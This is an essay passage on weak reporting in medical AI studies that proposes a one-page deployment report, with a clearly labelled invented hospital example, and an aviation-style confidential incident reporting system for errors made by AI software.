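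Ko and colleagues gave credit for an item only if a paper answered every question under it. An earlier review of 65 medical AI trials found that the typical paper met 90% of the checklist, but that figure includes many easy items, such as stating in the title that the study involves AI. The checklist also fits chatbots badly because it doesn't require papers to report the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model, even though changing them can change every answer.

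A study may score low on a reporting guideline because it was published before the guideline was. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) found that 19 studies reported 85% of the general items in DECIDE-AI but only 30% of the AI-specific items. Many of these studies predated DECIDE-AI. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026), papers on machine learning models met 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items, and all of the COVID-19 models reviewed predated that guideline. Whatever the cause, these scores measure how much information readers lack.

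Publishing a checklist doesn't seem to be enough by itself to improve reporting. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026) describes a check of research abstracts on joint replacement from two 18-month periods. Fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval for the model's performance, and the share did not rise between the periods. Good reporting also doesn't fix a weak study design. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (2026), a trial of a language model for newborn care in Kenya, followed the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline but had no control group. The paper states this limitation, so readers at least know not to attribute the improvement in care to the model.

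### A minimum deployment report

None of these checklists suits a law firm or hospital office that wants to describe its software on one page. Such a report would need at least seven items. The entries in this example are invented.

| Item | Question | Entry for an invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many deployments have started? | Six departments here; 140 hospitals in all, by the vendor's count |
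| Denominator | How many tasks do the results cover? | 24,000 drafted letters, of which nurses checked a random 1,200 |
| Error definition | What counts as a mistake? | Any wrong or missing dose, date, name or instruction; serious if it could have harmed the patient |
| Comparison | How did the alternative do? | Software: 48 drafts with errors (4%), 3 of them serious. Staff in six departments that drew a later start: 36 of 1,200 letters (3%), 2 of them serious |
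| Time period | When, and did the system change? | 1 March to 31 August 2026; the vendor updated the model on 2 June |
| Who chose the case | Who decided to publish? | The hospital, which registered the deployment on 10 February; the vendor could correct facts but not cut anything |
| What was stopped | Which parts ended early? | Two of the six departments, after eight and thirteen weeks; 18 of their 200 checked drafts had errors, and the totals include them |

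A customer story about this hospital could truthfully report that the software had drafted 24,000 letters, but leave out the two departments that gave up on it. In the remaining four, 30 of 1,000 drafts (3%) had errors, the same rate as the staff's, compared with 4% across all six departments.

The one-point gap between software and staff could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about half a point better to 2.5 points worse. The interval should be somewhat wider still, because letters from the same department are similar. Three serious errors in 1,200 drafts suggest about 60 among all 24,000, though the number could plausibly be from 12 to 175. Safety therefore depends on nurses catching those errors before the letters go out. One report can't show how the other 139 hospitals fared, but a buyer could ask for the same page from ten of them, chosen at random.

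### Secrecy, small firms and fast-changing software

Vendors could publish a range instead of an exact number of customers, which they will object is commercially sensitive because rivals can use it to estimate revenue. If the range were 100 to 199 hospitals, our manager could work out that her twenty success stories cover at most a fifth of the hospitals that tried the software. The minimum report also reveals nothing about how the software works. American law requires drug companies to register many of their trials, even though they also compete fiercely.

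A better objection is that the duty would burden small firms. Checking 2,400 letters at five minutes each takes 200 hours. But a small vendor could check 300 drafts in 25 hours and still estimate a 4% error rate to within about two percentage points, though a comparison would take more work. A regulator could also limit the duty to companies that advertise a performance figure, as the FTC's order against Workado does for one firm. Good small vendors might even benefit, since a credible report is one of the few cheap ways to compete with a famous brand.

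Software can also change before a study finishes. A hospital can set its measure and sampling method in advance and keep them the same as versions change. Nurses might check 100 random drafts every month and note the date of each update. One month's sample is too small to detect a rise in errors from 4% to 5%, but it would probably reveal a jump to 12%. Most of the trials that Ko and colleagues reviewed did not fully report versions and dates, and without these, readers can't tell whether a result is out of date.

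Organisations will try to game any register that affects sales. They might register after seeing early results, name a measure as vague as "efficiency", or split one deployment into twenty and publicise the luckiest. Automatic time stamps and requiring a single numerical measure would prevent the first two, and the register would expose the third because readers could see the other nineteen entries. Omitted failures are harder to spot, but an auditor could draw ten customers at random from a vendor's invoices and look for them in the register. If the vendor had hidden 20 of its 200 deployments, the auditor would find at least one of them about two times in three.

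### What aviation offers people who admit mistakes

Someone who honestly reports failures can lose a contract or a job, while a competitor who reports nothing appears to have had no failures. Aviation has partly solved this problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

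Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

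A similar body for AI could let a hospital warn others that its letter-drafting software sometimes leaves out a dose, without the hospital being publicly named. It would work alongside the laws that require companies to report serious incidents, and could collect smaller errors those laws don't cover. It should remove the hospital's name but keep the software's name and version, so that other users know which product to check. If a product had only three customers, the vendor could guess which one had reported the error, so the body might have to hold the report until the product had more customers.

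Confidential reports would not tell a buyer how often the software fails. NASA warns that its aviation incident database can't provide such rates, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of events people report. Pilots usually realise when they have descended too early, but a hospital may never notice that a letter omits a dose unless nurses regularly check a random sample of letters.
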